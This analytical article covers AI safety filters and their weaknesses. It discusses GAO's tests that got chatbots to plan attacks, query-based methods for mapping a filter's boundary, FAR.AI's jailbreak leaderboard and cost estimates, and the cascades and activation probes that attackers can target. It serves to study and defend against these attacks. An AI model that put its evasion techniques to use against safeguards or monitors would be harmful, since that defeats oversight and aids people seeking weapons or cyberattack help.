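F1 scores need careful reading, because if half the examples are harmful, a filter that flagged everything would score 67, which is better than many of the real filters. The very low scores are easier to interpret. LlamaGuard 4 caught 75.9% of the harmful cybersecurity examples but only 3.4% of those about privacy law. Some of these failures are probably deliberate omissions, because a company that sells a filter for violent or hateful posts may never have meant it to detect financial fraud. Either way, an attacker can use a public table to look up which subjects each filter misses.

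Kang and colleagues found that filters withstood attacks better when the risk was severe. That is the right priority, but it means people who want help with lesser offences can get past the filters more easily, and there are many more of them than people who want to build bombs.

Filters were also more reliable on conversations than on single requests. This fits Anthropic's experience that context helps, although conversations are also longer and so contain more material that might reveal the user's intent.

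A developer can fill a gap by adding training examples, but Kang and colleagues found that newer filters in the same series covered more kinds of risk while sometimes doing worse on common risks. Coverage can also shrink. In the table, LlamaGuard version 4 did better than version 2 on messaging but far worse on privacy law.

A larger filter isn't a reliable fix either. IBM's 3-billion-parameter filter beat the 5-billion-parameter version on finance, law and education. Running several filters with different strengths would close more gaps, but their false positives would add up. WildGuard caught 87.8% of harmful examples about streaming services, with an F1 score of 76.0, which implies that about a third of what it flagged was harmless. The harmless examples were designed to resemble the harmful ones, so the share of false positives among flagged items would be lower in ordinary traffic.

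These scores are a year and a half old, and newer filters may well do better on particular subjects. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard filters, which came out a few months later, work from a written policy, so they can cover a new subject without retraining, but they won't necessarily judge it well.

Language can create the same kind of gap. A large model learns many languages from its general training, but a filter's developers have to supply harmful and harmless examples in each language that matters. When a request is in a language with few examples, both systems receive the full text, but the model may understand it much better than the filter.

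When a prompt contains a picture with a caption, a filter that reads only text sees just the caption, while the protected model gets both. The developer can pay for a filter that reads images, or have another system describe the picture in words, but then the filter misses whatever the description leaves out. Poly-Guard sorts its text examples by domain, so it doesn't measure how large the gaps for languages and images are.

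### What the user claims

Showing a filter more of the exchange, or making the filter stronger, would not establish who is asking or why. A user who asks how a poison works may be a nurse, a novelist or a poisoner, and both the filter and the model it protects have only the user's own account as evidence.

In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested how well ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok could resist users with bad intentions (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a homemade bomb and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot produced information that GAO judged viable for an attack, including specific targets, in less than 12 hours.

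Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got around the obstacle every time with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and found some errors, such as roads in the wrong place.

GAO also notes that the information wasn't new. The chatbots turned it into plans within hours, work that might otherwise have taken weeks or months. This kind of harm is hard for a filter to catch because each fact may be public and fairly innocent, and the danger comes from combining the facts and from what the user means to do with them.

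GAO kept its techniques secret, so it isn't certain that the investigators lied about their purpose, but Anthropic's reply suggests that they did. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic told GAO it couldn't verify the findings but didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models.

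*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised follow-ups based on the replies. A static test using only those prepared prompts would therefore have given every platform a perfect score.

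Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found three that fell short of its current policy. Brinsa concludes that nearly every answer passes when graded alone, although the conversations as a whole produced a viable plan. That may be right, but the count doesn't rule out that the three bad answers contained most of the dangerous detail.

The tests can't show how often such attempts succeed or which chatbot is safest. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators tested each platform once and didn't disclose which platform gave which result. They also tested whole products, so a failure could come from a filter, the model's own training or the lack of any filter for that subject. The filters that Cunningham and colleagues describe, for instance, are for chemical, biological, radiological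 and nuclear weapons, not firearms. Still, people posing as non-experts succeeded in all four attempts, which is strong evidence that persistence and common techniques were enough at the time.

One remedy is to give the stated purpose less weight and consider what the answer would enable anyone to do. This hurts the nurse and the novelist, because the filter then treats them like the poisoner. Another remedy is to verify some users and give them more access. OpenAI is doing this with Astra, offering its advanced security skills first to a small group of testers and later to members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. People outside the programme have to wait, even if they have good reasons to ask.

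Developers could also design the safeguards to account for earlier refusals. In GAO's tests, investigators continued the conversation after refusals and then got the information. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account only after testing had ended, when they already had their plan. If a filter scores each new message without considering what it has already blocked, a user can keep rewording until something gets through. A filter that became stricter after each block would make that harder. It would also be hardest on honest users whose first request it had blocked by mistake, since they would naturally explain themselves and try again.

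## How attackers learn where a filter stops, and what it costs them

A user who keeps rewording a blocked request is searching for the filter's blind spots. The search takes longer when each reply reveals less. Researchers worked out the basic theory two decades ago, when the adversaries were spammers.

### Evading a filter by trial and error

Most machine-learning methods assume that the data don't react to the program that sorts them, but spammers rewrite their messages once a filter starts catching them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) therefore treats classification as a game. The spammer looks for the best response to the filter, and the developer builds the filter that does best against that response. In the paper's spam experiments, a filter built this way could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way.

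The spammer in that game knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn just by sending messages and seeing which ones got through. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows. The attacker also has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and every change to it weakens the pitch. The goal is to get past the filter while weakening the pitch as little as possible, and the attacker can succeed without understanding the whole filter.

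Lowd and Meek studied linear filters, which give each feature of a message a weight, add up the weighted features and block the message if the total is above a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way. When the features are numbers that the attacker can vary freely, the attack has four steps:

1. Start from the blocked message and change one feature at a time to match the allowed message. At some point the filter's answer flips, so the feature that changed last must matter.
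2. Adjust that feature, halving the range each time, to find a message almost exactly on the boundary between allowed and blocked.
3. From there, change each of the other features in turn and measure how far it has to move before the answer flips. A short distance means a large weight.
4. Go back to the ideal message and change only the feature that lowers the score most for its cost.

An attacker can find a filter's limit quickly by halving the range of possible values with each test. Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks transfers above a secret limit somewhere between $0 and $1,048,576. A test transfer of $524,288 rules out half the range, whether or not the filter blocks it. Twenty tests find the limit to within a dollar, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Raising the amount a dollar at a time could take a million tests.

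An allow-or-block answer gives the attacker at most one bit of information, and it gives a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If 1% of attempts get through, the average answer gives about 0.08 bits, because the attacker could usually have guessed that the filter would block. A filter that blocks nearly every attempt is therefore slow to map, at least until the attacker finds a message close to the boundary.

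Language is harder to search than a range of dollar amounts because a word is either in a message or not, so there is no midpoint between two sentences. Lowd and Meek proved that in this setting even finding out whether a particular word can ever change the filter's output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

If every change to a message is equally undesirable, an attacker can get it past the filter with fewer than twice as many changes as the minimum. The attacker starts from a message the filter allows, undoes any change from the intended message that turns out to be unnecessary, and replaces two changes with one wherever that still works, until neither step is possible. Lowd and Meek tried this on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with more than 250,000 features, and found the number of queries reasonable. Restricting the attacker to a small vocabulary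 made little difference.

Real spammers had also found a source of feedback. According to the news site 150sec, they put a tiny image in each email that loaded from their server when someone opened the message, so they knew it had reached the inbox. With this feedback, getting past a filter took fewer than thirty extra words instead of the hundreds it had often taken before.

The filters around today's AI models are harder to map than a linear spam filter because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. A disguised request also has to make sense to the protected model, which may refuse it anyway. An attacker can save effort by trying combinations of techniques that have worked before instead of searching word by word.

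### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured how well that approach works. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of them carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Of the rest, 17 change the request's form by encoding it or turning it into an image, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

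Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together, using harmful requests in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half in a domain, they tried it on 24 more, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it got harmful answers to at least 75% of the full set in any one domain, even if it failed completely in the other four.

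| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The raw counts understate the value of expertise, because the expert's set was half the size of the random one. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly chose a few techniques with a good record and left out those that rarely help.

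### How to put a price on a jailbreak

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of the first success is c/p. Random search on Grok 4.5 succeeded 63 times in 1,000, or about once in 16 attempts. Each attempt cost about $3.65 on average, so the expected cost of the first success was $58. Timm and colleagues got the same figure by dividing the total spent by the number of jailbreaks found.

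This doesn't work when every attempt fails, because p could be zero. But the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n. (The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%. The expected cost is then at least nc/3, or a third of what the tester spent.

That bound is consistent with many working jailbreaks or with none. If 0.3% of 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 working jailbreaks, and a test of 1,000 could still miss them all. If none worked, no budget would be enough to find one.

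In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost in more detail for an attacker who wants to spend as little as possible. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about 100 requests to confirm they are reliable. A universal jailbreak for a given domain then costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the appendix records no universal jailbreak for either model. Without the eight-request check, the attacker would pay roughly five to eleven times as much.

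In the appendix, the 3/n rule gives a lower bound of $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which no attack succeeded. Oddly, the figure does not change with the model's price or with whether the attacker does the quick check. It is safer to read it as a rough limit on what the test could detect than as the price of breaking a particular model.

The appendix also corrects for duplicates by counting ten jailbreaks built on the same trick as less than ten built on different tricks, which raises the attacker's estimated effort. Timm and colleagues compare the first case to looking for one slightly bigger needle in a haystack, and the second to looking for any of hundreds of scattered needles.

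This correction is questionable for the attacker they describe, who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first success. On average, that attacker waits just as long whether or not the working combinations resemble each other. The correction makes more sense as a measure of the developer's work, since one repair might stop all ten versions of the same trick.

Some details depend on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. In the appendix, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where any attack succeeded. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the count behind that number required success in only one domain, and no combination was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. The order of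 the models is more reliable because it stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

### Where the weak points are

The expert and the random search succeeded most often against largely the same models and domains. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by how often attacks succeeded, once for the expert and once for the random search. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding a different kind.

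Some agreement was likely because both sets of attacks used the same 67 building blocks, and ten pairs from two models are not much data. Still, the result suggests that someone with no expertise and few resources can find out which domains to concentrate on, and that a developer can use the same search to decide what to repair.

Attackers may be able to find the weak domains with even less effort. Timm and colleagues also sent the harmful requests undisguised and recorded how many the system blocked before the model wrote anything, as an input filter would. The table averages the results for their two sets of requests, one highly technical and one more openly harmful.

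| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 1% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 39% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

On Gemini and Grok, this early check stopped most undisguised requests only in biology. Biology was also the only domain with no universal jailbreak in the cost estimates. We would expect this if both developers had built a filter for biology and done much less elsewhere. An attacker could discover the pattern with a few dozen plain requests.

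Defenses other than an early check can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no chemistry requests at that stage and still had no universal jailbreaks, so its training or some later safeguard must have stopped the attacks.

Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The developer had apparently fixed the weakness in biology but not in the other domains, so an attacker who knew the old version's weak points could have used most of them again.

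The zeros for biology may slightly overstate how well the safeguards held. Timm and colleagues used automated graders, which missed a third of the biology answers that human reviewers judged to be successful jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, short of the 75% needed to count. The misses can't have been that even, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached 75%, but some real jailbreaks may have fallen just below the threshold. Grading errors are less likely to explain the improvement from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, because both were graded in the same way.

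### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker can also save money by practising on a different model, and sometimes the finished attack works on the target as written. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI evaluation, found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers got past the new model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

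Copying a public jailbreak word for word is less likely to work against a company that patches widely shared prompts. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they wrote a new version of each public jailbreak using the same mechanism. Several of these techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in all five domains, while others helped in some cases and hurt in others.

The test also shows that universal jailbreaks don't always transfer between models. All four models faced the same 1,500 combinations. On Grok 4.5, 448 of them were universal, but none were on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who had practised these techniques on Grok would not have found a universal jailbreak for Claude.

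Many attackers can go to the weakest model available because they don't care which one gives them a harmful answer, so the relevant price for them is Grok's $58. Only attackers who need a skill that the weaker models lack have to break a better-defended one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also argues that security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within an attacker's reach.

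That is the reason for its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a common minimum for all frontier developers. To meet Version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks from reliably getting detailed help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers already stop these attacks with publicly described defences, so a company whose model fails could have done better.

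This is a reasonable minimum, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how much security is enough. But a developer could train a model against the listed techniques and pass without making it much more resistant to other attacks. FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attacks change, which should help if it does so often enough.

### What fixed attacks miss

The leaderboard's biggest limitation is that it excludes adaptive attacks, including the kind of search that Lowd and Meek analysed. Timm and colleagues left them out because running such a search for every combination and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore much better evidence about casual attackers than about determined ones.

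AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also mentions an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, limited to cyber requests, that led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its launch.

Other tests suggest how much attackers can gain by adapting. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message attacks on 15 models with attacks that developed over several messages. Single messages rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4, but with longer attacks the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Longer attacks did worse than single messages against all three Amazon Nova models.

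Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks with several leading AI companies, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team eventually broke every frontier model it tested, but that dedicated engineering had made the attacks significantly harder. Making attacks harder is valuable even if it never makes them impossible, because some attackers will give up for lack of money, skill or patience.

FAR.AI's dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which took expert work to build. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some of the "successes" might have misled an attacker. But for some purposes an attacker needs only one harmful answer, which should usually cost less than a method that works on three-quarters of all requests.

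The July results are also becoming outdated. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gave Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20, the lowest on its list, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later gave Grok 4.7 93.31, which put it third. The attacks may have changed between the two, but a jump that large probably reflects at least some real improvement, so a universal jailbreak for the latest Grok may no longer cost $58.

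For other recent models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about biological weapons, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November 2026. These numbers aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, because a single success is much less than a universal jailbreak, but they show that attempts against the newest models still succeed often enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 34 on average to get one harmful answer from GPT-6.2 Astra.

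A public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026 suggests that attempts aren't independent in practice. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 people had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have only a 6% chance of failing every time. Many of the unsuccessful participants may have given up early, but one would also expect this pattern if a minority found methods they could reuse.

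### Making the search more expensive

A developer can raise the attacker's cost, c/p, by improving the filter, which reduces p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The developer can also increase c, the cost of each attempt, without changing the filter.

Anthropic charges for some requests to Claude Fable 5 even when a filter blocks them before the model has written anything. It says it does this "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to the filters for biology, frontier AI development and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not charge for hacking requests blocked at that stage.

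Charging for refusals matters most when the filter is already good. When one attempt in 1,000 gets through, the attacker pays for 1,000 requests per success if refusals are billed, but only one if they are free. When half of all attempts get through, charging for refusals only doubles the attacker's cost per success.

The charge for each refusal is small because there is no answer to pay for, so it deters amateurs running large automated searches more than a well-funded group. Honest customers also pay it when the filter blocks their requests by mistake. Anthropic limits that harm by charging only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. That is presumably why hacking is exempt, but the exemption lets attackers probe for free in one of the areas where misuse could do the most damage.

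Banning accounts can raise an attacker's cost further. If a company bans an account after 20 blocked requests and a new account costs $10, the ban adds 50 cents to each blocked attempt. Someone whose 1,000 attempts were all blocked would need about 50 accounts, for $500. Requiring proof of identity for each account would make this much more expensive, but it would also be much less convenient for everyone else. A stricter rule, such as a ban after three blocked requests, would also raise the attacker's cost, but it would soon catch honest biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work often triggers filters.

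A developer can also look for signs that an attacker is probing the filter. Lowd and Meek's method produces long runs of messages that differ by only a word or two. An attacker testing whether a jailbreak is universal has to put the same disguise around dozens of different harmful requests. Either pattern may be easy to see in a company's records even when each message looks harmless alone.

Similar messages alone are weak evidence of an attack, because a hospital that uses an AI model to summarise letters may send thousands built on one template. A batch is much more suspicious when the filter has blocked some of it. Attackers can respond by spreading their attempts over many accounts and several weeks, which makes the search slower and more expensive even if the company never catches them. Hiding whether the filter blocked a message would also slow the search.

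All these measures depend on the attacker doing most of the searching on the company's own system. The attacker can instead practise privately on a model with publicly available weights, where nobody charges for refusals, bans accounts or sees the queries. If the attack also works on the company's system, the attacker needs only a few attempts there. The measures therefore work best for a system like Claude Fable 5, which in FAR.AI's test resisted the attacks that worked on weaker models.

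## Cheap first-stage checks and layered filters

Filtering every message, whether from an attacker or an honest user, costs the company money. A cascade reduces that cost by using a cheap filter to screen everything and pass only suspicious messages to a more expensive one. But this gives attackers an easier target, since a message that gets past the cheap filter never reaches the better one.

### How a cascade works

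Suppose a company receives a million messages a day. The first filter scores them all and flags 55,000, or 5.5%. It passes these to a second filter instead of refusing them, and the second filter blocks the ones it also scores as harmful. The 945,000 messages that the first filter didn't flag go through without a second check.

If the second filter costs 1 cent per message, running it on every message would cost $10,000 a day. A first filter that costs 1% as much adds $100, and the second filter then costs $550 for the 55,000 messages it receives. The total is $650, or 6.5% of the original bill.

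When the first stage flags a harmless request, the company has to run a second check, but the user still gets an answer unless the second filter makes the same mistake. The developer can therefore set the first threshold much lower than if every flag led to a refusal.

The weakness is that the system blocks a harmful message only if both filters flag it. If the first filter catches a share r₁ of harmful messages and the second catches a share r₂ of those it receives, the cascade catches r₁ × r₂. With rates of 98% and 95%, it catches 93.1%. If an attacker's disguise cuts the first filter's rate to 50%, the cascade catches 47.5%, and even a perfect second filter would raise that only to 50%.

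Lowering the first threshold raises r₁ but sends more traffic to the expensive filter. In the example, doubling the share of traffic sent there from 5.5% to 11% would raise the daily bill from $650 to $1,200. The company therefore has a financial reason to tolerate some misses at the first stage.

Cunningham and colleagues began with a cascade of two text filters. The first filter uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade uses 43% of the compute needed to run the second filter on everything. They set the first filter's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own earlier red-teaming. This is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that the filter will catch a style of attack that nobody has tried yet.

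Cunningham and colleagues write that OpenAI's first stage instead uses a fast filter to check whether the content concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and that a second filter, which uses more compute, then looks for actual harm. A small filter can probably recognise a subject more reliably than an intention. An attacker would have to disguise the request's subject as well as its purpose.

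### Activation probes

The first stage can use much less compute if it is an activation probe, which reads the protected model's internal activations rather than the text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes each token. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to get a score.

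The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe scores an answer as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a running window so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. They also adjust the training so that the probe doesn't learn to flag harmless openings just because some harmful answers begin with them.

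On about 7,000 exchanges from past red-teaming, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller of two text filters and almost as few as the larger one, which was built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which matters less in a first stage than in a filter that refuses requests.

Probes and text filters tend to miss different things. A text filter has to decode a disguised request by itself, and it may not be capable enough. The protected model has to work out what the request means to give a useful answer, and its activations may then reveal that meaning to a probe, much as they would reveal the solution to a time-lock puzzle. But a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of those activations, while a text filter can follow an argument across several paragraphs.

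Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this difference. On jailbreak attempts, the larger text filter's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller text filter's. Combining the larger filter with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller filter, and used less compute.

### Where probes fail

Google has used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared several probe designs with language models prompted to act as filters. The table gives error rates for three of the probes and two of the language models.

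| Filter | Attacks in very long inputs missed | Attacks over several messages missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Requests retold as a narrative missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Redesigned probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 0.2% |
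| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The simple probe fails on long inputs because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose a 100-token harmful request scores 10 per token and is hidden in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average rises only from −1 to −0.999. The redesigned probe uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, so the surrounding code can't dilute the request's score.

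Taking the highest score can cause false positives on long inputs, as it does for filters that check text in pieces. One probe that relied on single high-scoring tokens caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Training on long inputs also fixed the original blind spot but cost 22 times as much, so the blind spot came largely from saving money on training.

No filter in the table is best at everything. The redesigned probe beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on long inputs and known jailbreaks, but missed about twice as many attacks as Flash did in the other two categories. Kramár and colleagues therefore relied on the probe alone when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Flash. This cascade made fewer errors than either filter alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, although the error bars were wide.

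An attacker can avoid Flash by making the probe confidently wrong. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

A probe's mistakes can also be easy to describe, which makes them easier to reuse. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) had a language model write test messages, with feedback after each round, for a probe that detects high-stakes conversations. The probe missed important administrative tasks when the text described them as procedures, and it raised false alarms over legal boilerplate for cheap purchases.

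### The cascade around Claude

In the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe monitors every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a text filter built on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text filter's.

The probe therefore affects the result twice. Suppose the system sends exchanges with a probe score above −4 to the text filter and blocks those with a final score above 0. If the text filter gives an exchange +3 and the probe gives it −2, the final score is 0.25 and the system blocks it. If the probe gives it −3, the final score is −0.3 and the answer goes through, although the text filter alone would have blocked it. If the probe gives it −5, the exchange never reaches the text filter.

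Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have done. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic. The table compares the system with its predecessors.

| System | Compute, relative to the first version | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% |
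| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text filters | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The new system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction, because newer models and better engineering also cut the text filter's own compute to about a third. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the compute for running Claude Opus 4.

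Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate for harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the company's 2025 paper on the original classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and measured from there the fall would be about a third. The probe doesn't seem to have reduced refusals, since the cascade without it refused slightly fewer queries.

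### What the red-teaming tested

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one attack that counted as high-risk by the same standard as before, and no universal jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

That is a good result, but luck could explain some of it. Testers had found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the older filters. If the new system were no stronger, the chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts would still be more than one in three. The comparison with the cascade of two text filters is even less conclusive. Testers found five high-risk attacks on that system in 569,000 queries, and if the two systems were equally strong, the new one would still do at least this much better by chance about half the time. The evidence that the probe saved money is much stronger than the evidence that it made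 the system harder to break.

The testers took part in a bounty programme that paid up to $35,000, and they received sample questions with marking criteria. As in the earlier rounds, every question was about weapons of mass destruction. The test therefore provides no evidence about cyberattacks or fraud, and little about attackers with more money or better tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text filters.

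*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) introduced an automated attack that needs to know only whether the filter flagged each attempt. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested it with 25 harmful biology prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Between 92% and 100% of the disguised prompts got past Anthropic's latest deployed filter, and the attack reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%.

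The paper describes that filter as an exchange classifier, so the result may not apply fully to a system that also uses a probe. Still, the result is strong evidence that hours of human effort poorly predict what an attacker can do with automated search.

### When layers multiply protection

A developer can also run two filters on every message and block it if either one flags it. If the filters' mistakes are independent, their miss rates multiply, so two filters that each miss 10% of harmful messages would together miss only 1%.

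Mistakes are rarely independent. If the filters miss shares m₁ and m₂, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises that share to 5.5%. With a correlation of 1 it is 10%, so the second filter adds nothing.

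When a cascade blocks a message only if both filters flag it, filters with different blind spots catch less than filters with the same ones. If each filter misses 10% of harmful messages, the cascade catches 90% when both miss the same messages but only 80% when their misses don't overlap, because a message that either filter misses gets through. In a cascade that runs a probe first, the text filter's different strengths therefore help only with exchanges the probe has passed on to it.

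Even when the correlation between the layers' failures is low, an attacker can still get past all of them, because the correlation is an average over some set of attacks and the attacker needs only one blind spot that the layers share.

Filters are more likely to share blind spots when their training has common sources. In Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe and the text filters were trained on the same kind of artificial examples, and the probe was trained to reproduce another text filter's judgments. If the written rules behind those examples leave out some kind of harm, every layer may miss it. More layers also mean more software that can go wrong. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding system could work as jailbreaks even when the filters were sound.

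Layers also protect less if an attacker can work on them separately, because the attacker can then combine the methods that defeated each one into a single attack.

### Testing the whole pipeline

Many jailbreak studies test a model without the filters that would normally surround it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added six filters, one at a time, and tested ten published attack techniques against seven models. It used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

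At least one filter detected nearly every technique. The table shows why the choice of filter matters. The first two columns cover plain requests, and the last two cover disguised requests aimed at GPT-4 Turbo.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Requests recast as code flagged | Requests reworded by a model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 1% | 61% |
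| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 39% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 100% | 24% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 0% | 79% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 97% | 97% |

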